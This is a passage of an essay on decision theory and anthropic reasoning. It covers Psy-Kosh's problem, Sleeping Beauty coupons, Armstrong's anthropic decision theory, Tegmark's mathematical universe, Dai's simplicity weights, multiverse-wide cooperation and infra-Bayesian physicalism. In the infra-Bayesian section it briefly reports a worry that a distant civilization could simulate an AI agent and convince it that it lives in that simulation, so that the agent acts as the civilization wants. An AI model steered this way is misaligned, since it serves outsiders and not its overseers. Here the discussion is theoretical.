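The formula counts the second choice twice, once as a consequence of the choice at the first exit and once by itself. The driver can avoid this by holding his probability of continuing at the other exit fixed at 2/3 while he considers the present choice. Continuing is then worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6, and exiting is worth 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6, so he has no reason to change his plan, which is the only one with this property. The driver can therefore use self-locating probabilities here without error if he combines them with CDT. A UDT agent gets the same answer without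 them. Both exits give S the same input, so the agent only has to choose the p that maximizes 4p − 3p².

### Psy-Kosh's problem

The same conflict can arise without copies or amnesia. The LessWrong user Psy-Kosh showed this in reply to Yudkowsky's 2009 puzzle about copies waking in red and green rooms. Slepnev restated the example in *Solve Psy-Kosh's non-anthropic problem*.

Ten people who care about the same charity sit in separate rooms. If a coin lands heads, one of them, chosen at random, becomes a "decider". If it lands tails, nine do. Each person learns only whether they are a decider, and each decider then says yes or no. If the deciders disagree, the charity gets nothing. Otherwise it gets:

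| | Heads (one decider) | Tails (nine deciders) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciders say yes | $100 | $1,000 | $550 |
| Deciders say no | $700 | $700 | $700 |

Beforehand, the group would agree to say no. But a person who learns that she is a decider should think tails 90% likely, since tails makes nine times as many deciders. If she assumes that any other deciders will answer as she does, saying yes is apparently worth 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $100 = $910. This is more than the $700 from saying no, so she says yes. Every other decider reasons the same way, and the charity receives $550 on average.

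Slepnev wanted to know what was wrong with the second calculation, and offered no points for answering that UDT recommends no. The 90% is correct, since it comes from an ordinary update on the evidence. Several readers thought the mistake was in the payoffs, and one suggested dividing each donation among the people who decided on it. Yes is then worth 0.9 × $1,000/9 + 0.1 × $100 = $110 and no is worth $140, a fifth of $550 and $700 respectively. This ranks the options correctly, but it isn't obvious why a decider should take credit for only a ninth of a donation that she could have prevented by herself.

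Holding the other deciders' answers fixed, as the driver did, helps less here. If the others say yes, yes is worth $910 and no is worth $70. If they say no, yes is worth $10 and no is worth $700. Each answer is the best choice when the others give it too, so a group of CDT agents could all give the worse one.

Another reader pointed out that the second calculation ignores the cases where she isn't a decider. She has no vote half the time, and heads is then 90% likely. If the deciders say yes in those cases, the expected donation is 0.1 × $1,000 + 0.9 × $100 = $190. Averaging this with the $910 expected when she is a decider gives $550. Always saying yes gains money when she has a vote but loses more when she doesn't, because the deciders reason as she does and also say yes in those cases.

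Counterfactual mugging has the same structure, and *SUDT*, a post about a simplified updateless theory, argues that Psy-Kosh's problem is a type of counterfactual mugging. Saying yes corresponds to refusing to pay Omega, because both improve the result in the situation the agent observes and worsen it in situations where the agent would have observed something else. One of Slepnev's readers went the other way and turned counterfactual mugging into a problem about two people who don't care about each other. A coin toss decides which of them is asked for $100, and if that person agrees to pay, the other gets $10,000. Both would have agreed to this beforehand, but the one who has been asked gains nothing by paying.

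An outsider who makes the decision alone can safely update. Suppose she opens one door at random and finds a decider. She should say yes and expect $910, because she can still say no when she finds someone who isn't a decider. Saying no gives the charity $700, so her policy averages $805.

### Adding or averaging the winnings

In Sleeping Beauty, even the group's goal is unclear. Beauty wakes on Monday, and if a fair coin landed tails, she wakes again on Tuesday with no memory of Monday. "Halfers" say that she should give heads a probability of 1/2, because she knew on Sunday that she would wake up and has learned nothing new. "Thirders" say 1/3, because only one of the three possible awakenings follows heads.

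The general principles behind these answers are the self-sampling assumption (SSA) and the self-indication assumption (SIA). Under SSA, an observer keeps the ordinary probability of each world and then treats herself as a random member of the observers in it. Under SIA, she treats herself as a random member of all the observers who might exist, which makes worlds with more observers more probable.

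Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, turns the problem into a purchase. At each awakening, Beauty can buy a coupon for £x that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. She will do the same at every awakening, so after tails she either buys twice or not at all. Her expected profit depends on how she combines the two purchases:

Winnings added: ½ × 2(1 − x) + ½ × (−x) = 1 − 1.5x

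Winnings averaged: ½ × (1 − x) + ½ × (−x) = ½ − x

If she adds, she should buy at any price below £2/3, as if tails had a probability of 2/3, even though the coin is fair. If she averages, she should buy only below £½, as if tails had a probability of ½.

Even if we know that she adds, we can't infer her beliefs from the price she will pay. It also depends on whether she counts the purchase at her other awakening as a consequence of this one:

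| Highest price Beauty pays | Counts only this purchase | Counts both purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Tails has probability ½ (SSA) | 50p | 67p |
| Tails has probability 2/3 (SIA) | 67p | 80p |

A CDT agent uses the left column and an EDT agent the right. As Armstrong notes, EDT with SSA generally leads to the same decisions as CDT with SIA. The bottom right entry counts the same thing twice, once in the probability and once in the payoff, as the driver did. If Beauty used that entry and the coupon cost 75p, she would buy it, although on Sunday she could see that this policy loses 12.5p on average.

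### Anthropic decision theory

Armstrong concludes that probability is the wrong tool for these cases. His anthropic decision theory uses only things that halfers and thirders agree on, such as the probability of the coin, what the agent wants, and the fact that identical copies will act alike. For identical copies he relies on three principles:

- An agent can commit herself to a future decision, unless her future self forgets the commitment or wants something different.
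- The history of a problem doesn't matter if the agents, choices, consequences and probabilities are the same.
- Agents should decide alike in two situations that offer the same possible joint decisions and the same utilities for each agent.

The first principle is enough for ordinary Sleeping Beauty, because Beauty can choose the best rule on Sunday. The second extends the answer to a version where a machine creates one or two people after the toss, so nobody exists on Sunday to make a plan. The third is necessary only when the copies are selfish. Armstrong concedes that a causal decision theorist could object that this third principle brings in evidential reasoning.

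For agents who aren't identical, anthropic decision theory uses linkings, which are restrictions on the joint decisions two agents could reach. A linking is self-confirming if it becomes true when both agents believe it. For identical agents, "We will decide alike" is self-confirming, but "We will decide differently" isn't, because they would still act alike if they believed it. An agent that follows the theory adopts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same, and then maximizes expected utility given that linking, using the ordinary probability of each world.

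Agents' decisions can be linked in some circumstances but not others. Suppose each Beauty adds up the copies' winnings and has a separate 50% chance of valuing the coupon at an extra 5p because she likes its color. Both will buy below about 67p and both will refuse above about 72p, so if they assume they will act alike at those prices, they will be right. Between about 67p and 72p, neither buys, but only as long as they don't assume that they will act alike.

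Armstrong describes his theory as the anthropic version of UDT and FDT. He doesn't claim it is ideal, partly because several linkings may be available and different agents may prefer different ones, which raises the bargaining problems discussed in the previous section.

### The Presumptuous Philosopher

Bostrom invented the Presumptuous Philosopher thought experiment to make the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) look absurd. Physicists have narrowed the universe down to two possibilities, one with a trillion observers and one with a trillion trillion trillion. They have no reason to favor either, and they are about to run an experiment to find out which is right. A philosopher tells them the experiment is unnecessary because the larger universe has a trillion trillion times as many observers, and SIA makes it more likely by the same factor. Even if the experiment favored the smaller universe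 by a million to one, he would still bet on the larger one at odds of 10¹⁸ to 1.

Armstrong supposes that the smaller universe contains one such philosopher and the larger one contains 10²⁴. If the philosopher cares about their total winnings, he should accept bets on the larger universe at these odds, because a win there pays off 10²⁴ times, while a loss in the smaller universe happens only once. This no longer looks presumptuous, because he considers the two universes equally probable but has far more at stake in the larger one. If he is selfish, Armstrong says, he doesn't value the other philosophers' winnings, so he bets at even odds.

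The selfish case is less simple than this suggests, because Armstrong himself distinguishes two kinds of selfishness. Imagine that heads creates either Sleeping Beauty or her double Snow White, with equal probability, and tails creates both. A "psychologically selfish" Beauty counts whoever exists after heads as herself, so she will pay up to 50p for the coupon. A "physically selfish" Beauty doesn't care what happens in a world where only Snow White exists. That halves the weight of the loss after heads, and she will pay up to 67p:

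¼ × (−x) + ¼ × 0 + ½ × (1 − x) = ½ − ¾x

The same reasoning applies to the philosopher. If any of the 10²⁴ possible philosophers could have been the one in the smaller universe, a physically selfish philosopher has almost nothing to lose there, so he again bets at odds of 10²⁴ to 1. His odds depend on whether he thinks of a lone philosopher in the smaller universe as himself, and that question is at least as obscure as the original one about probability.

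### Are disputes about anthropic probability really about preference?

The coupon calculations suggest that halfers and thirders may simply want different things. A similar difficulty arises whether their disagreement is described in terms of probabilities or values, which supports this reading. SSA's answers depend on the choice of "reference class", the group from which an observer treats herself as a random draw. Similarly, if Beauty maximizes the average payoff of everyone she cares about, the most she will pay for a coupon depends on how many bystanders, who never see a coupon, she includes in that group. She pays up to 50p with no bystanders, 57p with one and 65p with ten.

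The Doomsday argument also has a counterpart in preferences. By SSA, we should expect humanity to end sooner than we otherwise would, because being born so early would be surprising if a huge number of people were still to come. Armstrong compares two coupons that are equally likely to pay £1. One pays if humanity survives and grows, and the other pays if some unrelated event happens. Someone who cares about average welfare prefers the second coupon, because it might pay when the population is small, and £1 then raises the average more. She acts as if she expected doom, though she thinks survival is as likely as the unrelated event.

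But all ten people in Psy-Kosh's problem want the same donation, with nothing to add or average, so the problem can't be a dispute about preferences. They also agree that a decider should think tails 90% likely. They go wrong only in how they connect one person's choice to the choices of others who reason alike. In Sleeping Beauty, a halfer who knows that her winnings will be added can pay 60p for the coupon without changing her mind about the coin, because she knows she will buy twice after tails. Her preferences explain what she pays, but not why she disagrees with a thirder about the probability.

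A probability is also too easy to reinterpret as a preference. A man who carries an umbrella may think rain is likely, or he may think it unlikely but care a great deal about rainy worlds. UDT's formula multiplies the probability of a world by how much he cares about it, so we can't tell from his behavior alone which explanation is right. A commenter on *SUDT* raised a similar point about updating in general, since refusing to pay in counterfactual mugging is the best policy for an agent that cares only about the world where the coin landed heads. *SUDT*'s author agreed that the case for paying had to answer this and said that the posts so far hadn't.

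Looking back on the problems that UDT left open, Dai himself noted that it treats different approaches to anthropic reasoning as different preferences, which seems to sidestep the problem. He wondered whether this was right and, if so, where the preferences come from. Few people have a settled view about whether to add or average utility across copies of themselves, but a designer who writes a utility function for an AI has to specify an answer.

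Defenders of self-locating probability can say that people want to know things as well as bet on them. The physicists asked which universe they live in, and the philosopher's concern for other philosophers doesn't settle that question. Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, argues that this kind of inference applies to any set of things, not just observers, when we are uncertain how one of them was selected, so the established methods of probability should cover it. Psy-Kosh's 90% is a good example of such an inference.

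Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, offers a way to find such probabilities without treating oneself as a random observer. The agent conditions on everything she knows, expressed without words like "I" or "now". When Beauty wakes, she might notice an itch, a fly on the wall and a particular train of thought. Let ε be the small chance that any given awakening has exactly these details. After heads, the chance that such an awakening occurs at all is ε. After tails she has two awakenings, so it is:

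1 − (1 − ε)² = 2ε − ε²

For small ε, this is almost twice as large, so ordinary conditioning gives Beauty a probability of about 2/3 for tails, which is the thirder's answer.

Neal's method works less well for programs than for people, whose experiences are never quite the same twice. If both awakenings give an AI exactly the same input, ε is 1, and the AI is certain to receive that input whether the coin lands heads or tails. The probability of tails therefore stays at ½. The method no longer favors worlds with more copies when the copies are perfect, and the AI still has to work out how to count its two purchases.

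### Agents that care only about "this" copy

Another of Dai's open problems concerns agents whose goals refer to "me". UDT's utility function ranks whole worlds without marking any copy in them as "me", so it assumes the agent has no self-centred, or indexical, preferences. Humans seem to have many. Armstrong compares identical copies with such preferences to nationalists from different countries who all believe in "my country, right or wrong" but want different things because "my country" refers to a different place for each of them.

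These preferences change predictably when an agent splits. Suppose an agent is about to become two numbered copies, and copy 1 can then give up $1 so that copy 2 gets $10. Before the split, the agent cares about both copies, so it wants copy 1 to pay. After the split, copy 1 knows its number and cares only about itself, so it refuses.

*FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma* (loops, 2026) describes 1,000 identical agents, each of whom may volunteer by paying $1. If at least one does, everyone who didn't volunteer gets $1 million, while volunteers get nothing. The agents can't communicate or act at random, so if they all have the same observations, they must all make the same choice. Volunteering would then only lose them $1 each, so nobody should do it.

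In a variant of this problem, each agent has a different serial number. Like Dai's two numbered copies, agents that choose a policy before considering their numbers can all settle on the same plan, such as "number 1 volunteers and nobody else does". Each agent expects about $999,000 from such a policy before it considers its number, but agent number 1 pays a dollar and is certain to get nothing back. CDT and EDT agents don't volunteer, so they all end up with nothing. loops believes that the version of FDT that compares single outputs would do no better.

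Most people would probably give up the dollar, but we can replace it with the volunteer's life. If each agent values its life at $10 million, the policy is still worth $989,000 on average. Agent number 1 is now in much the same position as the agent in Bomb, because it knows that it won't be among the winners.

Kosoy argues that a rational agent would commit in advance to caring about its copies, so an agent that fails to do so has made a mistake, like someone whose plans for next week change whenever next week arrives. Armstrong similarly suspects that selfishness isn't a stable concept, because agents able to change their own definition of it would want to. Both arguments apply most clearly to an agent that thinks about copying before it happens. A copy that knows from the start that it is number 1 never had the chance to commit beforehand, and if it cares only about itself, it has nothing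 to gain by committing now.

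## What follows if many worlds, or all mathematical structures, are real?

In Sleeping Beauty and the volunteer's dilemma, somebody makes the copies on purpose. If reality is large enough, an agent also has unplanned copies in places its signals can't reach. The physicist Max Tegmark sorts the ways this could happen into four levels. Levels I to III are distant regions of space, regions with different physical constants, and the branches of quantum mechanics. According to the physics review *The sounds of science* (2024), these all share our basic spacetime. Level IV contains every possible mathematical structure, including those with no space or time.

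### A universe made of mathematics

*The Mathematical Universe* (Tegmark, 2007) starts from the claim, accepted by many physicists, that an outside world exists independently of humans. A complete description of that world must make sense to aliens or computers that share none of our concepts, so it can't rely on words like "particle" or "observation", which Tegmark calls baggage. Without such words, the description can contain only abstract entities and the relations between them, which is what he means by a mathematical structure.

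One of Tegmark's examples of a structure has two elements, 0 and 1, which add up in the usual way except that 1 + 1 = 0. If we rename them "even" and "odd", the rule becomes that two odd numbers make an even one. Renaming the elements doesn't change the relations between them, so this is still the same structure. Tegmark applies the same standard to physics and concludes that if some structure matches the physical world exactly, the world is that structure and not just something it describes.

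One could accept the match and still deny the conclusion. The world might be made of stuff that has these relations and also has properties of its own that no list of relations describes. Tegmark objects that these extra properties would have no observable effects. That is a fair objection, but it also means that no observation could show that they are absent.

Even if our world is a mathematical structure, other structures might not exist. Tegmark's *Parallel Universes* adds a separate assumption, "mathematical democracy", that all mathematical structures exist in the same sense. This would explain why the laws of physics seem suited to life, since observers can only find themselves in structures that can support observers. Aaronson's *This review of Max Tegmark's book also occurs infinitely often* calls the mathematical universe hypothesis "devoid of content", and *The sounds of science*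 calls Level IV, the multiverse of all mathematical structures, "far removed from normal science". Tegmark predicts that physicists will keep finding mathematical regularities in nature, but physicists who reject the hypothesis expect that too.

A mathematical structure never changes. Tegmark compares it to a whole videotape rather than a single frame. An agent's decision is part of this fixed structure, just as an agent's output is part of a constant program. The agent can still affect the structure, in Nesov's sense of ambient control, if the structure's contents depend on what the agent's algorithm returns.

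### Dai's default setting

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai proposes Level IV as the default setting for decision theory. The agent has preferences over all mathematical structures instead of a list of world programs. Dai suggests representing these preferences by a utility function over combinations of sentences in formal set theory. The agent tries to "optimize" all of mathematics, but it can influence only the parts that depend on its decisions and take into account only the parts it can reason about.

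Dai gives two reasons for the proposal. We can't rule out that all mathematical structures exist physically, and we might care about some of them directly, even if they don't exist physically. A decision theory that covers Level IV therefore works whether or not Tegmark is right. But the solutions to Dai's two open problems, logical uncertainty and the translation of human wishes, must then cover all of mathematics.

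Such an agent can usually still make everyday decisions while caring about other universes, as a small example shows. Suppose it cares about two structures, A with weight 2/3 and B with weight 1/3. In A, its algorithm S can keep a gift worth 3 or give it away for nothing in return. B is worth 30, whatever S does. The agent knows from its input that it is answering a call in A.

Keep: 2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × 30 = 12

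Give away: 2/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 30 = 10

B adds 10 to both scores, so the agent keeps the gift, as it would if it had never heard of B.

Now suppose that B contains a predictor who adds 9 to B's value if S would give the gift away in A. Giving is then worth 1/3 × 39 = 13, so the agent gives. If the predictor is fallible, giving is better only when giving raises the probability of the reward by more than 2/3.

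Level IV contains every possible predictor, including ones who reward keeping the gift. If B's weight is divided equally between a structure with each kind, their effects cancel:

| What B contains | Keep | Give away |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that depends on S | 12 | 10 |
| A predictor who rewards giving | 12 | 13 |
| Half its weight on a predictor who rewards giving, half on one who rewards keeping | 13.5 | 11.5 |

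A Level IV agent acts sensibly only if its weights are sensible. In the last row, the agent behaves ordinarily again because the two predictors have equal weight. If one had much more weight, the agent would follow that predictor's wishes, like the agent whose prior contained Lizard World.

### What do the weights measure?

Dai's *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009) compares four interpretations of the weight an agent gives to a possible world:

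| Which worlds are real | What the weight measures | Dai's difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Only one | How likely this world is to be the real one | Nothing explains why that world is real, and the agent knows nothing about how it came to be |
| All of them | How likely the agent is to be in this world | Before any observation, no world seems likelier than another, but they can't all have equal weight |
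| All, but to different degrees | How real this world is | The degrees of reality seem arbitrary |
| All of them | How much the agent cares about this world | The amount of care also seems arbitrary |

Dai leaned towards the interpretation in the last row because arbitrariness is less of a problem there. People may care about whatever they like, but their beliefs before seeing any evidence shouldn't contain information that has no source. He also saw that this interpretation might only add another hard problem to those already grouped under "values", and in 2014 he was still unsure whether it was right. Similarly, some philosophers of quantum mechanics hold that an agent should care about all the branches she will split into, and that probabilities measure how much she should care about each.

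On this view, a weight of 1/3 on structure B means the agent cares half as much about B as about A, and UDT's calculations stay the same.

A commenter on Dai's post asked why people shouldn't adopt a wishful-thinking prior, which puts all the weight on worlds where everything turns out well. Dai replied that people don't choose their weights for comfort, just as they don't improve their lives by assigning infinite utility to everything. He asked whether the commenter, if given a watertight argument that all possible worlds are real, would put all their money into lottery tickets for the sake of the worlds where those tickets win. If not, he argued, they already cared more about the simpler worlds, where tickets usually lose. The commenter agreed that this was a good point but still wanted to know what they would actually experience, noting that wishing for things hadn't made them appear.

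### Why simplicity?

Dai's answer relies on the usual proposal for the weights, which favors simple worlds. It treats each world as a program for a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program, and gives a program of n bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. Structures A and B would get weights of 2/3 and 1/3 if they were the only structures and B's program were one bit longer. A law of gravity with a special exception for next Tuesday might take 20 more bits than the plain law, so it would get about a millionth of the plain law's weight.

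Someone who wants to treat all worlds alike can arrive at much the same weights. Dai suggested dividing one's care equally between programs that begin with 0 and programs that begin with 1, then splitting each half equally according to the next bit, and so on. A universe fully specified by the first 10 bits gets 1/1,024 of the total, because every program that begins with those bits produces it. Simple universes then matter more only because more programs produce them.

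The weights still depend on the choice of computer. In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, Matolcsi (2026) imagines a machine whose programming language has "Bigfoot is standing next door" built in, so a very short program can describe a world where he is there. Two observers with different machines will agree if they see enough evidence, but that doesn't help someone who has to decide now whether to open the door.

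The method also excludes worlds that no program can produce. Tegmark suspects that only computable structures exist, partly because that would make weights easier to assign. Matolcsi mentions an old question of Dai's that counts against being certain of this. If trustworthy aliens say they have a halting oracle, the device that Slepnev gave his 2011 agent, a prior restricted to computable worlds gives their claim zero probability, whatever they do to demonstrate it.

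Dai has also argued that people can't stray too far from simplicity weighting even if they don't like simplicity. In a comment on *I like simplicity but not that much*, he points out that a brain contains a finite amount of information, which limits how a person can distribute their care among worlds. If a program of k bits can calculate someone's weights, simplicity weighting gives every world at least about 2⁻ᵏ times as much weight as that person does. This is a weak constraint, because k could be in the billions for a brain. It also doesn't stop anyone from giving some very simple worlds no weight at all.

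Scott Garrabrant, who defends the caring interpretation, says he cares more about worlds with simple laws because he finds them more beautiful. Slepnev asked him whether monkeys, fish or bacteria had the same preference, since evolution adapts creatures to their own environment and not to a mixture of all possible ones. Garrabrant replied that evolution produces minds that rely on simplicity in the worlds where relying on it works. That explains why creatures expect simple patterns around them, but not why they would care less about the inhabitants of a complicated universe.

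Matolcsi's *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities* (2026) rejects any special status for simplicity. He could equally rank worlds by how dramatic they are, giving a weight of ½ to the most dramatic, ¼ to the next, and so on. He estimates that simplicity accounts for only about 0.1% of his caring. Yet he behaves much as Garrabrant would, because the most dramatic worlds probably contain dragons that defy gravity, and he has seen only objects that fall at the usual rate. His algorithm receives such input mainly in worlds with simple laws, so his choices mainly affect those worlds. He estimates that about 1% of his influence reaches all other kinds of worlds, although he admits that the numbers are made up. He thinks they might justify calling his grandparents a bit more often.

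The same reasoning applies in the urn example, where an agent that never updates still acts as if it had learned from each ball. It partly answers the complaint that the weights are arbitrary, since people who care about very different worlds can still agree on what to do after seeing the same evidence. The agreement fails if distant parties reward or punish what the agent does here, because the agent's choice then affects worlds where it would never receive its current input.

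### Trading with someone you'll never meet

The predictor in structure B might want something in return for its reward. Nesov remarked that an agent can control any mathematical structure that "knows about you", if the agent also knows about that structure. If the other structure is also an agent, the two could trade without exchanging goods or messages, each doing what the other prefers on the understanding that the other does the same.

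He also described a limit on this kind of control. Suppose someone sends a perfect simulation of your mind off on a spaceship. If you then learn something that the simulation doesn't, you can't use it to control what happens on the ship, because the simulation's decisions don't depend on that information. The parties to a distant trade therefore have to rely on what they both know or can deduce.

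In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld (2017) develops a version that needs only a very large universe, not Level IV. He applies Hofstadter's idea of superrationality to civilizations that can never interact. If we give some weight to the values of distant agents who reason as we do, they are more likely to give some weight to ours.

Suppose half of all civilizations want music and the other half want gardens. Each can spend everything on its own goal and produce 10 units of it, or compromise and produce 8 units of its own goal and 5 of the other. If they all compromise, one music civilization and one garden civilization together produce 13 units of each, instead of 10.

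A music-loving civilization has to ask how much its own choice bears on the others'. Let s be the increase in the chance that another music-loving civilization compromises if this one does, and r the same increase for a garden-loving one. For every pair of distant civilizations, the total change in music is:

5r − 2s

Compromising therefore produces more music if r is more than 40% of s. If the civilization's reasoning matches only that of its fellow music lovers, r is zero and compromising only loses music. But in a large universe, compromising can produce more music even when the correlations are very weak. With a billion pairs, and r and s both equal to 1%, the civilization gives up 2 units at home and can expect 30 million more elsewhere. Compromising appeals only to agents who care what happens far away. Someone who wants music only on their own planet gains nothing, because distant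 civilizations can't produce any there.

Oesterheld's *Invitation to comment on a draft on multiverse-wide cooperation* argues that an agent can benefit from helping others even if they can't help it in return. Agent X may help agent Y, who can't do anything for X, because this makes it more likely that X gets help from agents for whom X can't do anything. X doesn't have to check afterwards whether they helped, but it does have to know, before choosing, that they think about such problems in a similar way.

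That still requires a lot of knowledge. The music lovers have to believe that garden lovers exist, estimate how many there are, and work out what sort of gardens they want. The garden lovers have to do the same for the music lovers. Each side must also expect the other to take the argument seriously. Matolcsi thinks people often overestimate how closely their decisions are linked to other people's. Someone who votes because they follow FDT, for example, is linked only to the few voters who also base that decision on FDT. Most of Hofstadter's twenty friends defected, which is another reason for caution.

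### Evidence or logic?

EDT and FDT agents can both accept the argument for compromise, but they measure r and s differently. An EDT agent counts any correlation between the choices, while an FDT agent counts only what depends on its decision function.

Suppose evolution tends to make intelligent species generous, but nobody knows how strongly. A generous act is then evidence that distant species are generous too. An EDT agent counts this in favor of the act, but an FDT agent doesn't, because evolution, like the cancer gene, doesn't depend on the agent's decision function. If an EDT agent already knows how generous its own species is, its choice gives it little additional evidence. If the distant species have worked through the same argument about cooperation, both agents count the connection between their choices in favor of generosity.

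The distinction affects what people should do. Oesterheld suggests that multiverse-wide cooperation could make some moral campaigning pointless, because promoting one's own values is evidence that people with other values are promoting theirs, and the campaigns may cancel out. For an FDT agent, this conclusion holds only to the extent that the same reasoning produces both campaigns, and not if the campaigners just happen to be equally stubborn.

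The idea is now usually called *Evidential cooperation in large worlds*, a name that fits Oesterheld's argument better than Nesov's. In 2023, Johannes Treutlein tried to make it precise by modeling it as a bargaining problem between agents with incomplete information about one another. In the example, 8 units of one's own goal and 5 of the other is only one possible compromise, and the civilizations have to settle on the same one without communicating. Also in 2023, Lukas Finnveden examined whether humans could cooperate in this way with distant AI systems. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* of the research includes questions about whether our choices are analogous to theirs. The center's predecessor organization did some of this research, but the center no longer lists it among its priorities.

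### Caring about which programs the universe runs

Every program runs somewhere in the Level IV multiverse, but infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory by Kosoy and Alexander Appel, lets an agent care about which programs its own physical universe runs. They designed it to fix a fault in AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, which treats itself as separate from the environment that sends it observations.

The laws of physics contain no such division. AIXI therefore needs "bridge rules" to specify which physical events count as its camera image and which count as its actions, and these rules may take longer to write down than the laws. AIXI also judges simplicity from its own point of view. "All my pixels turn black" is a very simple event by that standard, so AIXI takes seriously the hypothesis that physics changes when somebody throws a towel over the camera. Kosoy and Appel also worry that a distant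 civilization could simulate such an agent in a world with especially simple bridge rules. The agent might become convinced that it lives in the simulation and then act as the civilization wants.

In the new theory, a hypothesis describes both the state of the physical universe and the outputs of all programs. An operation called the bridge transform then determines, roughly, which programs the universe runs. The agent locates itself by checking on which inputs the universe runs the agent's source code. Its preferences depend on which programs run and what they return.

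An ordinary Bayesian can't make this distinction. If the agent already knows that 2 + 2 = 4, every universe seems to contain the answer, so the operation implies that nearly every program is always running. The question is meaningful only if the agent treats a program's output as open. Infra-Bayesian hypotheses allow this because they can leave such facts unspecified.

The mathematics also has an unwelcome consequence, the monotonicity principle. If we ignore differences in what programs return, a universe that runs more of them can never be worse than one that runs fewer. Kosoy illustrates this with a selfish agent whose only possible experiences are being in a red room and being in a green room. The agent must rank having neither experience at the bottom and having both at the top, though it may allow ties. It therefore can't prefer the green room alone to both, even if it hates being in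 the red room.

For such an agent, death is the worst possible outcome, and an additional copy of itself is never a bad thing, however miserable the copy is. Nothing is worse than the total destruction of the universe, and creating a separate world full of suffering can't make matters worse. Most people reject all of this. A reader asked how the theory could represent humans, who easily imagine fates worse than death, and Kosoy answered that she didn't know. She doubts that taking the programs' outputs into account helps much. A year after publishing the theory, she reported that every solution she knew of required accepting something philosophically strange. She still considered the theory her best guess at how an agent should reason about a universe that contains it. As an account of what to value, though, it has a serious defect, because it can't rank a world of torture below an empty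 one.

### When the sum has no answer

Carlsmith's *On infinite ethics* points out that we might affect infinitely many people, either causally or acausally. In an infinite universe, an agent may have infinitely many copies. If it takes an umbrella, it helps infinitely many people who get rained on and burdens infinitely many who don't. It can't compare the two totals by counting, because both are infinite.

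Weights were supposed to solve this, but they do so only if utilities don't grow too fast. Suppose the nth world has a weight of 2⁻ⁿ and a utility of (−2)ⁿ / n. Its contribution to the agent's expected utility is then (−1)ⁿ / n, and the total is:

−1 + ½ − ⅓ + ¼ − …

The series adds up to about −0.69 in this order, but rearranging its terms can make it add up to any number, and mathematical structures have no natural order. Weighting structures by simplicity doesn't prevent the problem, because a short program can describe a universe with an enormous population, so the number of people affected can grow far faster than the weights shrink.

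Limiting utility removes the difficulty. If no world can be better than +1 or worse than −1, and the weights add up to 1, the total always lies between those limits and doesn't depend on the order. Matolcsi uses such a limit. He divides his care among different ways of weighting worlds and moments. If he gives one of them 2%, it can never contribute more than 2% of his total, and that share would stay the same if he learned that space contains a hundred times as many stars as he thought. Some people will find this hard to accept, because a hundred times as many happy lives would count for no more than before.

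The 2026 post *PSA* proposes doing without weights. It draws on a paper by Toby Ord about number systems in which infinity plus one is larger than infinity. An agent could then add up everything it cares about across all possible worlds and compare the infinite totals directly. The author acknowledges that the result would again depend on the order of addition. A universal Turing machine might provide an order, but that would bring back the arbitrary choice of machine. A commenter objected that counting worlds gives the wrong odds for a quantum coin whose two outcomes have unequal probabilities. The author replied that the method would add up whole universes and keep the usual quantum probabilities within each one.

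One critic of multiverse-wide cooperation has noted that infinity is also a problem for it. The universe must be large enough to contain many agents who reason alike, but not so large that their gains and losses become infinite. The music lovers could expect 30 million extra units because there were a billion pairs of civilizations. If there were infinitely many pairs, the amount of music would be infinite whatever they did.

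### Does anyone have preferences about mathematics?

Garrabrant tells a story in which researchers simulate a civilization in a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that changes according to a fixed rule. The civilization is about to face a disaster when the researchers cancel the simulation, so nobody will ever find out whether it survives. The narrator still hopes that it would survive if someone ran the rule for long enough. If this hope makes sense, we can care about a mathematical structure that no physical system ever runs.

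But the hope seems to be about the people, not the rule. One of Garrabrant's readers objected that humans evolved to care about other humans, and perhaps about animals and aliens that resemble them, so it makes little sense to care less about people because "they run on uglier physics". This is a strong objection to simplicity as a basic human value. It is weaker against Dai's method, which gives every program an equal share and never ranks people by the beauty of their physics. It also doesn't show that people who exist only as mathematics don't matter.

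Another critic, writing on LessWrong, doubts that any practical agent can form preferences over a mathematical multiverse, and adds that agents that tried would tend to lose out to rivals that put all their resources into the universe around them. The critic sees imaginary computations as a tool that agents use to succeed in the real world, and thinks it's a mistake to treat them as places. The point about competition is plausible, but it concerns which agents will survive, whereas Dai was asking what an agent should do given what it cares about.

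An agent that cares only about its own universe still faces this question. A fairly short program can run every other program by running one step of program 1, then another step of program 1 and one step of program 2, and so on, adding a new program each round. Our universe might be such a program, or one of the programs it runs, and simplicity weighting gives that hypothesis a non-negligible share. If it is true, the real universe contains every computable world, and an agent that cares about what happens in it has to decide how much each world counts.
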